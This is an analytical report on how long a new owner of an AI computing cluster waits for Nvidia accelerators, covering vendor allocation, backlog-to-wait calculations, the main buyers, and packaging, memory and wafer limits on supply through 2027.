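# AI chip lead times and vendor allocation for new cluster owners

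## Who makes, sells and buys AI accelerators

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for that work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most developers rent these chips from cloud companies, which can deny or withdraw access. This report calls that a cloud cutoff. A developer that owns its accelerators is safe from a cloud cutoff, but it first has to get tens of thousands of them. Only a few companies make these chips, and demand exceeds supply, which raises the question of whether a chipmaker could also cut off a developer's access to computing.

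A single accelerator is of little use for a large model, so developers connect thousands of them through fast networking into a cluster that can work on one job. A new cluster owner is an organisation buying its first large group of accelerators to run itself instead of renting them. Before the chips arrive, the chipmaker can act against such a buyer by declining to sell or deliver them (a refusal to supply). It has much less control over the chips once they are in the buyer's own racks (its installed stock). How much control it has before then depends on how the chips are shipped and who handles them along the way.

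### From wafer to rack

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators, rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and AMD's MI350 all use the same narrow range of manufacturing processes, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on TSMC.

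A die also needs memory very close by, or it would sit idle much of the time. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks a few millimetres from the processor. The chip designer has to secure the stacks before advanced packaging can begin. This step, which TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), joins dies and memory stacks into one accelerator. Memory and packaging have limited accelerator production more than the supply of dies has. Nvidia's November results, as reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), include plans to expand this part of the supply chain with the packaging companies Amkor and Siliconware and with Ibiden and Unimicron, which make the substrates that chips sit on.

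A server maker has to build the packaged accelerator into a machine before a developer can use it. According to Nvidia's annual filing, the Blackwell generation's machine is a liquid-cooled, rack-sized system of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The newer Vera Rubin generation, which began shipping in August 2026, also comes in racks of 72 GPUs. In a May announcement, Nvidia (2026) named Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn among the builders of Vera Rubin systems. It counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries across the whole supply chain.

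The server makers listed above are not independent sources, because they control assembly and delivery but depend on Nvidia for the design, and none can build a rack without GPUs that Nvidia has agreed to sell. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a supercomputing blogger's notes from Nvidia's annual conference, describes a display of the liquid-cooling assemblies that different manufacturers make for Vera Rubin. The only difference Lockwood could find was that some had a black powder coat. Even the screws were in the same places. A server maker that departs from Nvidia's reference design risks coming late to market with hardware that loses value fast, so hardly any try. Gross margins are consistent with Nvidia's control, as Nvidia kept about 73% of its revenue as gross profit in fiscal 2024, while Foxconn, the leading maker of parts for the 72-GPU racks, kept about 6%.

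For the last step, the buyer needs a building with enough electricity and liquid cooling, and people who can handle the equipment. Lockwood describes the first generation of 72-GPU racks as so delicate that a technician who pushes in a server tray too hastily can bend a pin, and the whole rack then has to come out of service for repair.

### Direct purchase, server makers and renting

A developer can buy accelerators from Nvidia, buy them through a server maker or rent them, and these options differ more in their contracts than in the hardware. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) defines direct customers as those who buy from it, including server makers, distributors, cloud providers and "AI model makers". Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer. Nvidia lists AI model makers in both groups, so a developer may be either kind of customer.

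A developer that buys directly gets its GPUs from Nvidia and completes the build with its own staff or a hired integrator. It can instead buy finished racks from a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which holds the contract with Nvidia. Nvidia may still know where the racks are going, particularly if the order is very large, but it does not sell to the developer and would have to go through the server maker to refuse that developer.

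Nvidia does not publish the share of its output that passes through intermediaries, but its filing breaks down revenue by where direct customers are headquartered. Those headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion, or 28%, of the quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue, and their purchases were three times as large as a year earlier. Taiwan has no AI developers or clouds on that scale, and Nvidia cautions that the end customer may be somewhere else, so most of this revenue presumably comes from server makers buying on behalf of others. The total share passing through intermediaries is probably higher than 28%, because American server makers are counted in the US total. One direct customer, which Nvidia does not name, accounted for 16% of the quarter's revenue and could be a cloud company or a server maker.

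A developer that rents accelerators uses machines that a cloud company has bought and owns. Even very large developers rent. In its November results, Nvidia reported that it had expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin machines through cloud providers.

Renting is also the usual way to get access to accelerators that Nvidia doesn't make. AMD sells to outside customers as Nvidia does, but Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon produce their chips primarily for their own data centres. Lockwood concludes that leading developers don't need Nvidia to build world-class models, because in March 2026 none of the three top-ranked AI models depended on Nvidia alone, and only four of the top ten did. That seems right about the technology, but it is less help to a new cluster owner, because Anthropic, Lockwood's main example, relied on capacity from Google and Amazon, two of the cloud companies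 that such an owner would be trying to do without.

### What an order of 50,000 GPUs amounts to

A developer that wants a first cluster of 50,000 GPUs would need 695 racks at 72 GPUs per rack.

Nvidia publishes no list price for a rack, but a rough figure can be worked out from its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, put Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre power at $25 billion with Blackwell equipment and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Kress also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At the Vera Rubin rate, the campus would bring Nvidia $170 billion, which is about $113,000 per GPU, or $8 million per 72-GPU rack. The Blackwell rate gives about $5 million per rack.

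Both numbers are rough, because they divide the cost of all Nvidia's equipment, including networking, among the GPUs and leave out the server maker's charges and the building. The Blackwell figure is probably too high, since the older racks draw less power and more of them fit into a gigawatt. The Vera Rubin figure may also be off, because the Ohio buildings open only from fiscal 2029 and could receive a later generation of chips. Still, $5 million to $8 million is a much narrower range than outsiders had in the spring. Lockwood guessed then, from Nvidia's habit of pricing by value, that Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell, whereas the increase is 60% on Kress's figures.

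The 50,000-GPU order would then cost between $3.5 billion and $6 billion for the Nvidia equipment and, by the Ohio ratio, need about 140 megawatts. It would be among the largest purchases almost any company ever made, but even at the upper price it would be only about 5% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for one quarter. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, forty times the example order. The planned Ohio campus, which OpenAI will lease, would hold thirty times as many GPUs as the example order. Kress expected the specialist GPU clouds to end 2026 with a combined 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 a year before. The example cluster would add less than 2% to that.

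### The buyers

Data centres supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia divides this revenue into only two parts. The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion worth (56%), and all other data centre customers bought $47.5 billion (44%), as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

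In Nvidia's quarterly table, the smaller customers' share fell from 52% in the spring of 2024 to 31% by the autumn of 2025 as the hyperscalers' spending surged, then recovered to 45.3% in the July quarter. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's commentary on the results, treats the July figure as their peak, but it was only their highest share since the autumn of 2024.

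These figures are also shares of Nvidia's sales, not of all accelerators. Google and Amazon fill part of their data centres with chips they design themselves, which Nvidia's tables leave out, so the hyperscalers' share of the world's accelerators must be above 56%. Tunguz points out that this makes them both Nvidia's biggest customers and its competitors. They also have the money to keep buying. On the August call, Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

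Specialist GPU clouds, known as neoclouds, are prominent among the remaining customers. The better known include CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. They buy accelerators to rent them out and, unlike the hyperscalers, do not design competing chips. According to Kress, part of their recent growth came from hyperscalers renting extra machines because they could not build their own capacity fast enough.

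Governments also buy accelerators, mostly indirectly. Kress said that Nvidia's government-backed business had more than tripled in a year, without giving an amount, and that it runs primarily through regional neoclouds. Kress said this is because a country will give land and power to a local cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. The examples included Yotta in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL in Malaysia.

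The existing buyers most similar to a new cluster owner are companies outside the AI industry that run accelerators on their own premises. They make up a small market. Over the twelve months to July, Nvidia took $8 billion from car makers for such installations and $7 billion from finance, manufacturing and health care combined. These sales were roughly 5% of its data centre revenue for the period. The buyers include the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, and drug companies such as Roche and Lilly.

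Nvidia's accounts do not report sales to AI developers separately. The closest available figure is Kress's forecast that the AI labs whose purchases Nvidia helps to finance will account for roughly a quarter of its business next year. That quarter overlaps with all the shares above, because hyperscalers and neoclouds often buy the GPUs that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to train their models. When a developer decides to own its cluster, world demand for accelerators may therefore hardly change, but Nvidia receives the order from a customer that has never bought hardware on this scale instead of from an established cloud company.

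## Lead time, backlog and the wait for a working cluster

Estimates of how long a first-time buyer must wait for accelerators vary widely. In late November 2026, Taiwanese manufacturers quoted 14 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's main data-centre products. Two months earlier, American dealers had described waits of two weeks to a year. Some of the disagreement is real, but some comes from reports that treat four different quantities as one.

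A quoted lead time is a seller's forecast, on the day of the order, of how long the goods will take to arrive. The actual delivery time can be longer if a part runs short or the seller serves another customer first, and the first racks of a large order may arrive months before the last. The backlog is the amount, in dollars or racks, of orders that the seller has accepted but not yet delivered. Estimating a wait from it also requires knowing how fast the seller delivers. The time until the cluster runs depends on the building, power supply, installation and testing as well as delivery. A developer that wants to stop renting cares mostly about this time, which sellers' quotes leave out.

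### The quotes of late 2026

The November figures come from original design manufacturers (ODMs), which build servers to other firms' designs. They told Taiwan's Commercial Times that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks and GB300 orders about 14 to 26, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. The B300 is a Blackwell GPU that server makers typically build into servers of eight. The GB300 combines the same kind of GPU with Nvidia's own CPUs and goes into the 72-GPU racks. A buyer who ordered on November 25, when these reports appeared, could expect a GB300 rack between early March and late May 2027, and B300 servers between late May and the start of September.

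Some secondhand reports combine the lead times for the two products. Sina Finance (2026) gave a single range of 26 to 40 weeks for the B300 and GB300, which makes the shortest wait for a rack appear nearly twice as long.

Eastmoney's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026) also reports that suppliers expect most projects ordered in the past two quarters to complete delivery only in the second or third quarter of 2027. A project ordered at the start of September 2026 would then take between 30 and 56 weeks, well beyond the range quoted for a GB300. Both numbers may be right, because a quote can describe the wait for a typical machine, while a project is complete only when its last server arrives.

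None of this is firm evidence. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, notes that the supply-chain sources are anonymous and that Nvidia publishes no lead times. Faisal also writes that existing orders are mostly on schedule, which would mean the longer waits fall on new buyers. But the products listed as on schedule are workstations, personal computers and servers with a smaller class of GPU, so we can infer little from them about a B300 order from last summer.

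The American accounts are from September. For *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, Martin (2026) interviewed dealers that install Nvidia systems for customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts said that Dell, MSI and others were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. A director at a larger dealer, who asked not to be named, said that an enterprise might wait eight to 12 months (35 to 52 weeks) "before they even see infrastructure".

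Waits may well have grown, but the figures of 12 to 16 weeks in September and 26 to 40 in November are not enough to establish that they did, let alone that they doubled. Rudometkin did not say which GPUs the quotes were for, and the anonymous director's upper figure was already longer than anything the ODMs quoted in November.

### Why the quotes are so far apart

Lead time depends more on the product than on the size of the machine. In the Taiwanese figures, a DGX Station, a desktop workstation with a GB300 chip, takes 26 weeks, as long as the slowest quote for a 72-GPU rack. Nvidia's RTX Pro cards take more than 26 weeks.

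None of the reports explains why B300 servers take longer than GB300 racks. Nvidia and the ODMs may be prioritizing the racks. Shortages of minor parts could also be responsible, since a server can't ship without them even if its maker has enough GPUs. The market research firm TrendForce expected lead times for baseboard management controllers, the small chips that monitor a server, to rise from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks because chip factories were prioritizing more profitable and urgent AI orders.

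Supermicro's two-week offer was for machines it already had in stock. Rudometkin said the company had taken the risk of buying them before it had customers. This helps a buyer who needs a few dozen servers, but a server maker seems very unlikely to keep 695 racks, worth about $3.5 billion even at Blackwell prices, without a buyer.

An order's share of Nvidia's sales also depends on which product the buyer chooses. The 50,000-GPU order looked small compared with Nvidia's total sales, but it is large compared with sales of a new generation. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At roughly $8 million per rack, 695 Vera Rubin racks would have accounted for 28% of that revenue. The same number of Blackwell racks, at $5 million each, would have accounted for about 4% of Nvidia's other data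 centre revenue.

These percentages are rough because Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The companies Blackwood lists as already running the new racks are all cloud providers: CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Supply of the new generation has also fallen short of earlier expectations. TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments from 29% to 22% and put Blackwell's share above 70%, so a first-time buyer in a hurry would do better to ask for Blackwell.

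The wait probably depends most on whether a buyer already has an allocation, a share of future output that the seller has set aside for them. A cloud company with an allocation receives machines on a schedule it agreed long ago, so the lead time quoted for new orders barely affects it. Among the people Martin interviewed, the anonymous director described the customers most like a new cluster owner, enterprises that want their own machines because they won't put their data in a cloud. If allocation does matter most, eight to 12 months is a better first guess for a new owner than 12 to 16 weeks, though it comes from one person and those enterprises were presumably buying far fewer than 50,000 GPUs.

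### From backlog to waiting time

If a seller fills orders in the sequence in which they arrive, and delivers at a steady rate, then

wait = backlog ÷ delivery rate.

If a server maker has 3,000 racks on order and ships 100 a week, a new customer's first rack leaves after 30 weeks. If the customer has ordered 695 racks, the last one leaves about seven weeks later, in week 37.

Dell's AI server orders had reached $60.2 billion by late November, according to Faisal, but estimating the waiting time also requires knowing how much of that Dell has yet to deliver and how much it delivers per week.

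Growing output shortens the wait. NVIDIA reported 20% revenue growth from the July quarter to the October quarter. If the imaginary server maker raised its shipments by 20% every quarter, starting from 1,300 racks in the first, it would clear the same 3,000 racks in 27 weeks instead of 30. Revenue grows faster than deliveries when prices rise, though, and Vera Rubin equipment costs 60% more per gigawatt than Blackwell.

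Priority affects the wait more than growth does. Suppose favoured customers hold half the backlog and receive 60 of the 100 racks shipped each week. Everyone else has 1,500 racks on order and shares the remaining 40 a week. The total backlog and the factory's output are the same as before, but the new customer's first rack now ships in week 38. Even if the customer then gets all 40 racks every week, the last of its 695 ships in week 55. A new cluster owner waits behind every order the seller will fill before its own, including orders that favoured customers have yet to place.

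The formula also gives a rough estimate of how waits will change. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Martin cites an average analyst estimate of $411 billion in revenue for the current fiscal year. Doubling that gives $822 billion, and 70% growth gives $699 billion. If customers ordered the full $822 billion and cancelled nothing, $123 billion would be left undelivered at the end of the year, adding about nine weeks to the average wait.

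That is probably too pessimistic. Customers' forecasts are not orders, and in a shortage some buyers order the same machines from two sellers and later cancel one order. In November, Nvidia also raised its forecast for the year, as Shilov reports, so it may be able to fill more of the demand than it expected in August.

### Nvidia's trillion-dollar order total

Nvidia has announced an order total, reported at more than $1 trillion through 2027, that appears to be the backlog figure for the formula. Dividing this by the October quarter's revenue of $115.8 billion gives a wait of 8.6 quarters, or a little over two years. A developer ordering today would get its first rack around the end of 2028.

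This can't be right, because the total runs only to the end of 2027. Customers have ordered much of this equipment for particular dates. A cloud company that orders racks in 2026 for a building that opens in the autumn of 2027 has nowhere to put them sooner, so the gap between order and delivery doesn't delay it. Amazon's agreement to install 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028 is also spread out over time.

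The total may also include equipment that customers already have, as an earlier version did. Nvidia's $500 billion total, which Kress explained in November 2025, covered Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, so it included most of a year's deliveries that had already been made. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the two quarters to October 2026 alone was about $196 billion. Anyone using a total from before those quarters as a backlog would have to subtract at least the Blackwell and Rubin share of that revenue.

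The delivery rate is also changing. Nvidia took in $212 billion in those two quarters and expects $130 billion in the current one. Sales could reach nearly $700 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, based on applying the August growth forecast to the analysts' estimate. That adds up to $1.04 trillion over seven quarters, so the order total is about as large as the sales Nvidia was already planning for the period.

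How much a new buyer can get depends on what the $1 trillion covers. If it covers only undelivered orders, it exceeds the roughly $830 billion that Nvidia can expect to sell between now and January 2028, and a newcomer could get a large share only if another buyer gave one up. If it includes orders delivered since the start of 2025, as the earlier total did, a good part of the 2027 output is still available. The ODMs' quotes fit the second reading better, because ODMs would be unlikely to offer new customers racks within 26 weeks if Nvidia had sold everything through 2027. However, they may be offering racks from their own allocations, which could be far too small for an order of 50,000 GPUs.

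Reports on Nvidia's results also include its commitments, which Shilov puts at $390 billion, or $540 billion for all commitments to suppliers and customers together. These are Nvidia's own promises, for instance to buy components. They don't directly measure the orders it has yet to fill, though they are easy to mistake for a backlog.

### How 50,000 GPUs would arrive

An order of 695 racks won't arrive all at once, so the weekly pace matters as much as the date of the first delivery. The table below works through the GB300 quotes, with the first rack arriving in either week 14 or week 26. It shows what share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, at the October quarter's level, each pace would represent if a Blackwell rack sells for roughly $5 million.

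| Racks per week | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | Weeks from first rack to last | Last rack, if the first comes in week 14 | Last rack, if the first comes in week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6% | 12 | week 26 | week 38 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 17 | week 31 | week 43 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 35 | week 49 | week 61 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 70 | week 84 | week 96 |

The whole order arrives within the quoted 14 to 26 weeks only if the first rack comes as early as possible and the rest follow at the fastest pace, 60 racks a week. That is a lot for a newcomer. Over the year to July, all the world's car makers together bought the equivalent of about 30 Blackwell racks a week in Nvidia equipment for their own premises. Twenty a week seems more reasonable for a buyer with plenty of money and no history with Nvidia, and at that pace the last rack arrives after about a year.

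The wait would be longer with B300 servers. The developer would need 6,250 servers of eight GPUs each. At the same pace of 1,440 GPUs a week, the last would arrive in week 61 if deliveries started in week 26, or in week 75 if they started in week 40.

A slow delivery does less harm because a cluster can start work before it is complete. At 20 racks a week, the developer has its first 10,000 GPUs seven weeks after deliveries begin, and could move smaller training runs onto them while still renting for the largest. But a slow delivery also lets the seller keep some of its leverage for longer. Seventeen weeks in, the developer has received about half the order, and the seller can still hold back the rest.

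### Power and buildings

While the chips are on order, the developer has to prepare a site with about 140 megawatts of power. This work runs beside the chip order, so the two times should not be added together. The cluster starts after whichever takes longer, plus the time for installation and testing:

time to a working cluster = the longer of (chip delivery, site preparation) + installation and testing.

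If a developer's chips will arrive in 40 weeks but its building will take 80 weeks to finish, getting the chips 20 weeks sooner through another buyer's cancellation doesn't help. The developer would have to store the racks or ask the seller for a later delivery date. Even hyperscalers have been renting extra machines because they could not build fast enough.

With staged delivery, the site can also be ready in stages. The first 139 racks hold 10,000 GPUs and need about 28 megawatts, so a developer with a fifth of its power connected can use a fifth of its order.

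Installation and testing take longer with an unfamiliar chip. TrendForce saw a risk of delays in shipments of servers with custom accelerators because companies such as Meta and Amazon needed time to validate and tune the chips. A new cluster owner that buys standard Nvidia racks avoids most of this, but it still has to connect hundreds of them and find the faulty parts. In September, the anonymous director in Martin's article said it took eight to 12 months just for the equipment to arrive, "let alone" for the customer to put it into production.

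### Is the shortage easing?

GPU rental prices are the quickest public indicator of scarcity. A company that can't get its own GPUs can rent them, so a long queue for new machines pushes up rents on those already running. Rents can change with each new contract, whereas a factory needs months to change its output.

GPU rental prices rose for most of 2026. According to Eastmoney, Nvidia said in its November results that customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, were paying up to twice the original price, and that the B300's rental price had risen more than 60% since launch. The Hopper figure is striking because one would expect a GPU to get cheaper to rent once a better one is available. But it is a maximum, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that its products hold their value.

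The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reportedly found that rental contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November 2026. If that is right, it is the clearest sign of easing so far, but the drop is modest. A price that rose 60% and then fell 10% would still be 44% above where it began. One month's fall could also reflect a few large contracts, or a lot of new capacity opening at once.

Some buyers may be dropping out of the queue. Eastmoney reports that some newer cloud companies have postponed expansion because they are finding it harder to raise money, and that they may order fewer additional GPUs. The broker Guosheng Securities blames high interest rates for raising the cost of AI data centres. Cancelled orders would move a new cluster owner with cash up the queue. But renting may not get cheaper, because a cloud company that buys fewer GPUs also has fewer to rent out.

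A deliberate slowdown in AI development would presumably also shorten the queue. When OpenAI's Sam Altman and others called for one in September, Martin asked people in the industry whether customers were becoming more cautious. Chris Kapusta of GDT, a dealer whose customers include about 20 neoclouds, had seen no sign that they were. Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at Circular Technology, did not expect the debate to change the near-term outlook for infrastructure.

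Nvidia is also reportedly moving some production from gaming GPUs to data centre chips. According to TechPowerUp, a Chinese trade forum claims that graphics card makers will receive 20–30% fewer gaming GPUs between November and January, and industry sources expect the freed wafers to go to data centre chips. The claim covers only China. The shift would probably add little to data centre supply, because Nvidia's sales outside data centres were only $8.2 billion in the October quarter, and memory and packaging are also short.

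Larger additions to supply will take longer. In October Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers to expand substrate and optical part production, packaging and chip testing. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the new capacity will become available from 2027 through 2028. At the lead times quoted in late 2026, a developer that orders in December should receive its first racks before most of that capacity exists, though at 20 racks a week the later part of its order might benefit.

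## What limits total supply and who has booked it

New factories will raise the supply of accelerators in 2027 and 2028, but their owners have already sold much of the output. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Other chip designers will not be able to buy from the new lines. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all the new lines running in the third quarter of 2028.

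A new cluster owner buys finished machines, so it depends on Nvidia having reserved enough substrates and wafers, and having GPUs it hasn't already promised to other customers. Analysts publish many estimates of how much the factories can make and a few of how much each chip designer has booked, but Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its booked supply is still unsold.

### How one short part holds up the rest

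Each B300 or Rubin GPU contains two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026). TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that links them. It processes interposers in wafer form, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. These packaging wafers are separate from the logic wafers that TSMC cuts into processor dies.

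The number of GPUs that Nvidia can finish depends on whichever part runs out first:

GPUs = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging wafers × GPUs per wafer).

If Nvidia has dies and packaging for 100,000 GPUs but only 640,000 memory stacks, and each GPU needs eight, it can finish only 80,000 GPUs, and more packaging would not increase that number.

The parts also have to be ready at different times. Epoch AI estimates that, for chips made in 2025, TSMC produced the dies about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged them about eight weeks before, when the memory also had to be ready. If TSMC has not started a GPU's dies, the GPU is therefore about four months from shipping, and a server maker still has to build it into a rack. The shortest quote for a GB300 rack in November was 14 weeks, which a server maker can offer only if the GPUs were already in production when the order came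 in, either for stock or for another customer.

Packaging is the quickest of the three inputs to expand. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. In July, TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its next orders among equipment makers, so machines ordered then would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest. TSMC can also outsource packaging, and Amkor and ASE already do some of it. Intel has a competing method called EMIB.

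Logic wafer capacity takes longer to add. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) explains that TSMC has to build more cleanroom, the dust-free factory space, before it can install equipment. It forecast that TSMC would fall short of demand for its 3-nanometre process, N3, for the next two years. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, well after the AI boom began. In 2026, Nvidia and Amazon began moving their main accelerators to N3, which AMD and Google had already adopted. Nvidia's Vera CPUs and some of its networking chips also use N3.

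TSMC makes the dies for Blackwell GPUs on an older 4-nanometre process, so a new cluster owner that accepts Blackwell avoids the N3 shortage, though its GPUs still need packaging and memory.

HBM comes from the same factories as the ordinary memory in phones and PCs. It uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation used in Rubin. A B300 or Rubin GPU also holds 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell GPUs, and Nvidia wants faster memory, which manufacturers struggle to produce without a high defect rate.

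The memory makers are also short of cleanroom space. They could switch existing lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but ordinary memory prices have risen so much that it earns about as much as HBM under current contracts, or more. Nvidia and its rivals would probably have to pay more for HBM to make switching worthwhile.

### Packaging capacity since 2023

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures below are outside estimates. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from benchmarks that Epoch AI collected and from Chan and colleagues. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relays a range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a summary of a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, reports that TSMC planned for 110,000 by the end of the year and will end up above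 130,000.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Nvidia's share of all CoWoS wafers that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 45% |
| 2024 | 32,000–40,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 62% |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 59% |
| 2027 | 160,000–260,000 | probably lower |

The shares are Morgan Stanley's, and they include wafers that Nvidia sends to Amkor and ASE.

The range for 2027 is wide partly because analysts raised their estimates during the year. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reported a forecast of 160,000 to 170,000 in April. By July, the DigiTimes report gave 200,000 as the low end and 240,000 to 260,000 as possible. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), from September, also reports that TSMC is planning for 260,000, but in 2028.

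In May TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year on average from 2022 to 2027. Morgan Stanley estimates that capacity was 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022, and 80% annual growth would take that to about 189,000 by the end of 2027. The spring forecasts therefore look too low, and 200,000 looks about right. This conclusion depends heavily on Morgan Stanley's estimate.

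The number of GPUs TSMC can package grows more slowly than its wafer capacity because each wafer yields fewer of the newer GPUs. Morgan Stanley estimates that one packaging wafer yields 27 of the older H200s, 14 B300s or eight Rubins. If TSMC had used all of its roughly 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 for B300s, it would have packaged 980,000 GPUs a month. If it used 130,000 wafers a month entirely for Rubins, it would package 1.04 million. Total computing power would still rise a lot because each Rubin can do far more work, but a developer waiting for a certain number of GPUs would gain much less than the increase in wafers implies.

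Estimates of Nvidia's booking for 2026 agree fairly well. *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes figure of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, described as over half of TSMC's capacity. Morgan Stanley's estimate in May was 875,000, including 680,000 at TSMC. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, it could process about 1.2 million. Nvidia's share would be 57% on Morgan Stanley's figure, or about 70% if the whole DigiTimes booking is at TSMC.

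Nvidia's share may have peaked. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects it to fall in 2027 as AMD uses more CoWoS. Much of the increase is for AMD's Venice, a server CPU. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts Venice at about 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000, and Nvidia at about 1.2 million, up 57%. That growth rate implies Nvidia used about 760,000 in 2026, which is less than either of the other estimates, so one of the numbers is wrong. Nvidia would still get several hundred thousand more wafers, which matters more to its customers than its share does.

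### Which input was short in 2025

Epoch AI tried to measure which input was limiting production. It estimated how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon made in 2025, largely from their revenue and the likely price of each chip. It then used die sizes, memory capacities and defect rates to calculate how many logic wafers, how much HBM and how many packaging wafers those accelerators required, and added the parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It divided each total by the world's supply, shifting the dates to allow for the weeks between making a part and shipping the accelerator. Because many of the figures are guesses, Epoch ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reported the median.

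The four companies used over 90% of both CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. A company short of logic wafers could in principle have outbid phone makers for some of the rest, but there were few other buyers to outbid for packaging.

The packaging result is the more convincing of the two. Epoch compared use with an estimate of what TSMC could process, so a figure near 100% means the lines were nearly full. The figure may be a little high, because Amkor and ASE also had some capacity. For HBM, Epoch compared use with Micron's estimate of the size of the market, about $31.6 billion after the adjustment for timing. Accelerators are the main use of HBM, so they would account for most of that market whether or not memory was scarce. The 90% figure therefore doesn't establish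 that HBM was short in 2025, though it may well have been.

Epoch also counted all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers together, so a plentiful supply from the older processes could hide a shortage from the newest, which became the most important in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

### From packaging to wafers and memory

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described packaging as tight but easing, with N3 wafers as the main constraint. It added that TSMC had little reason to build more packaging lines than it had dies to fill. In June, TrendForce reported investors' estimates that CoWoS supply was about 20% short of demand and would be about 10% short by the end of the year.

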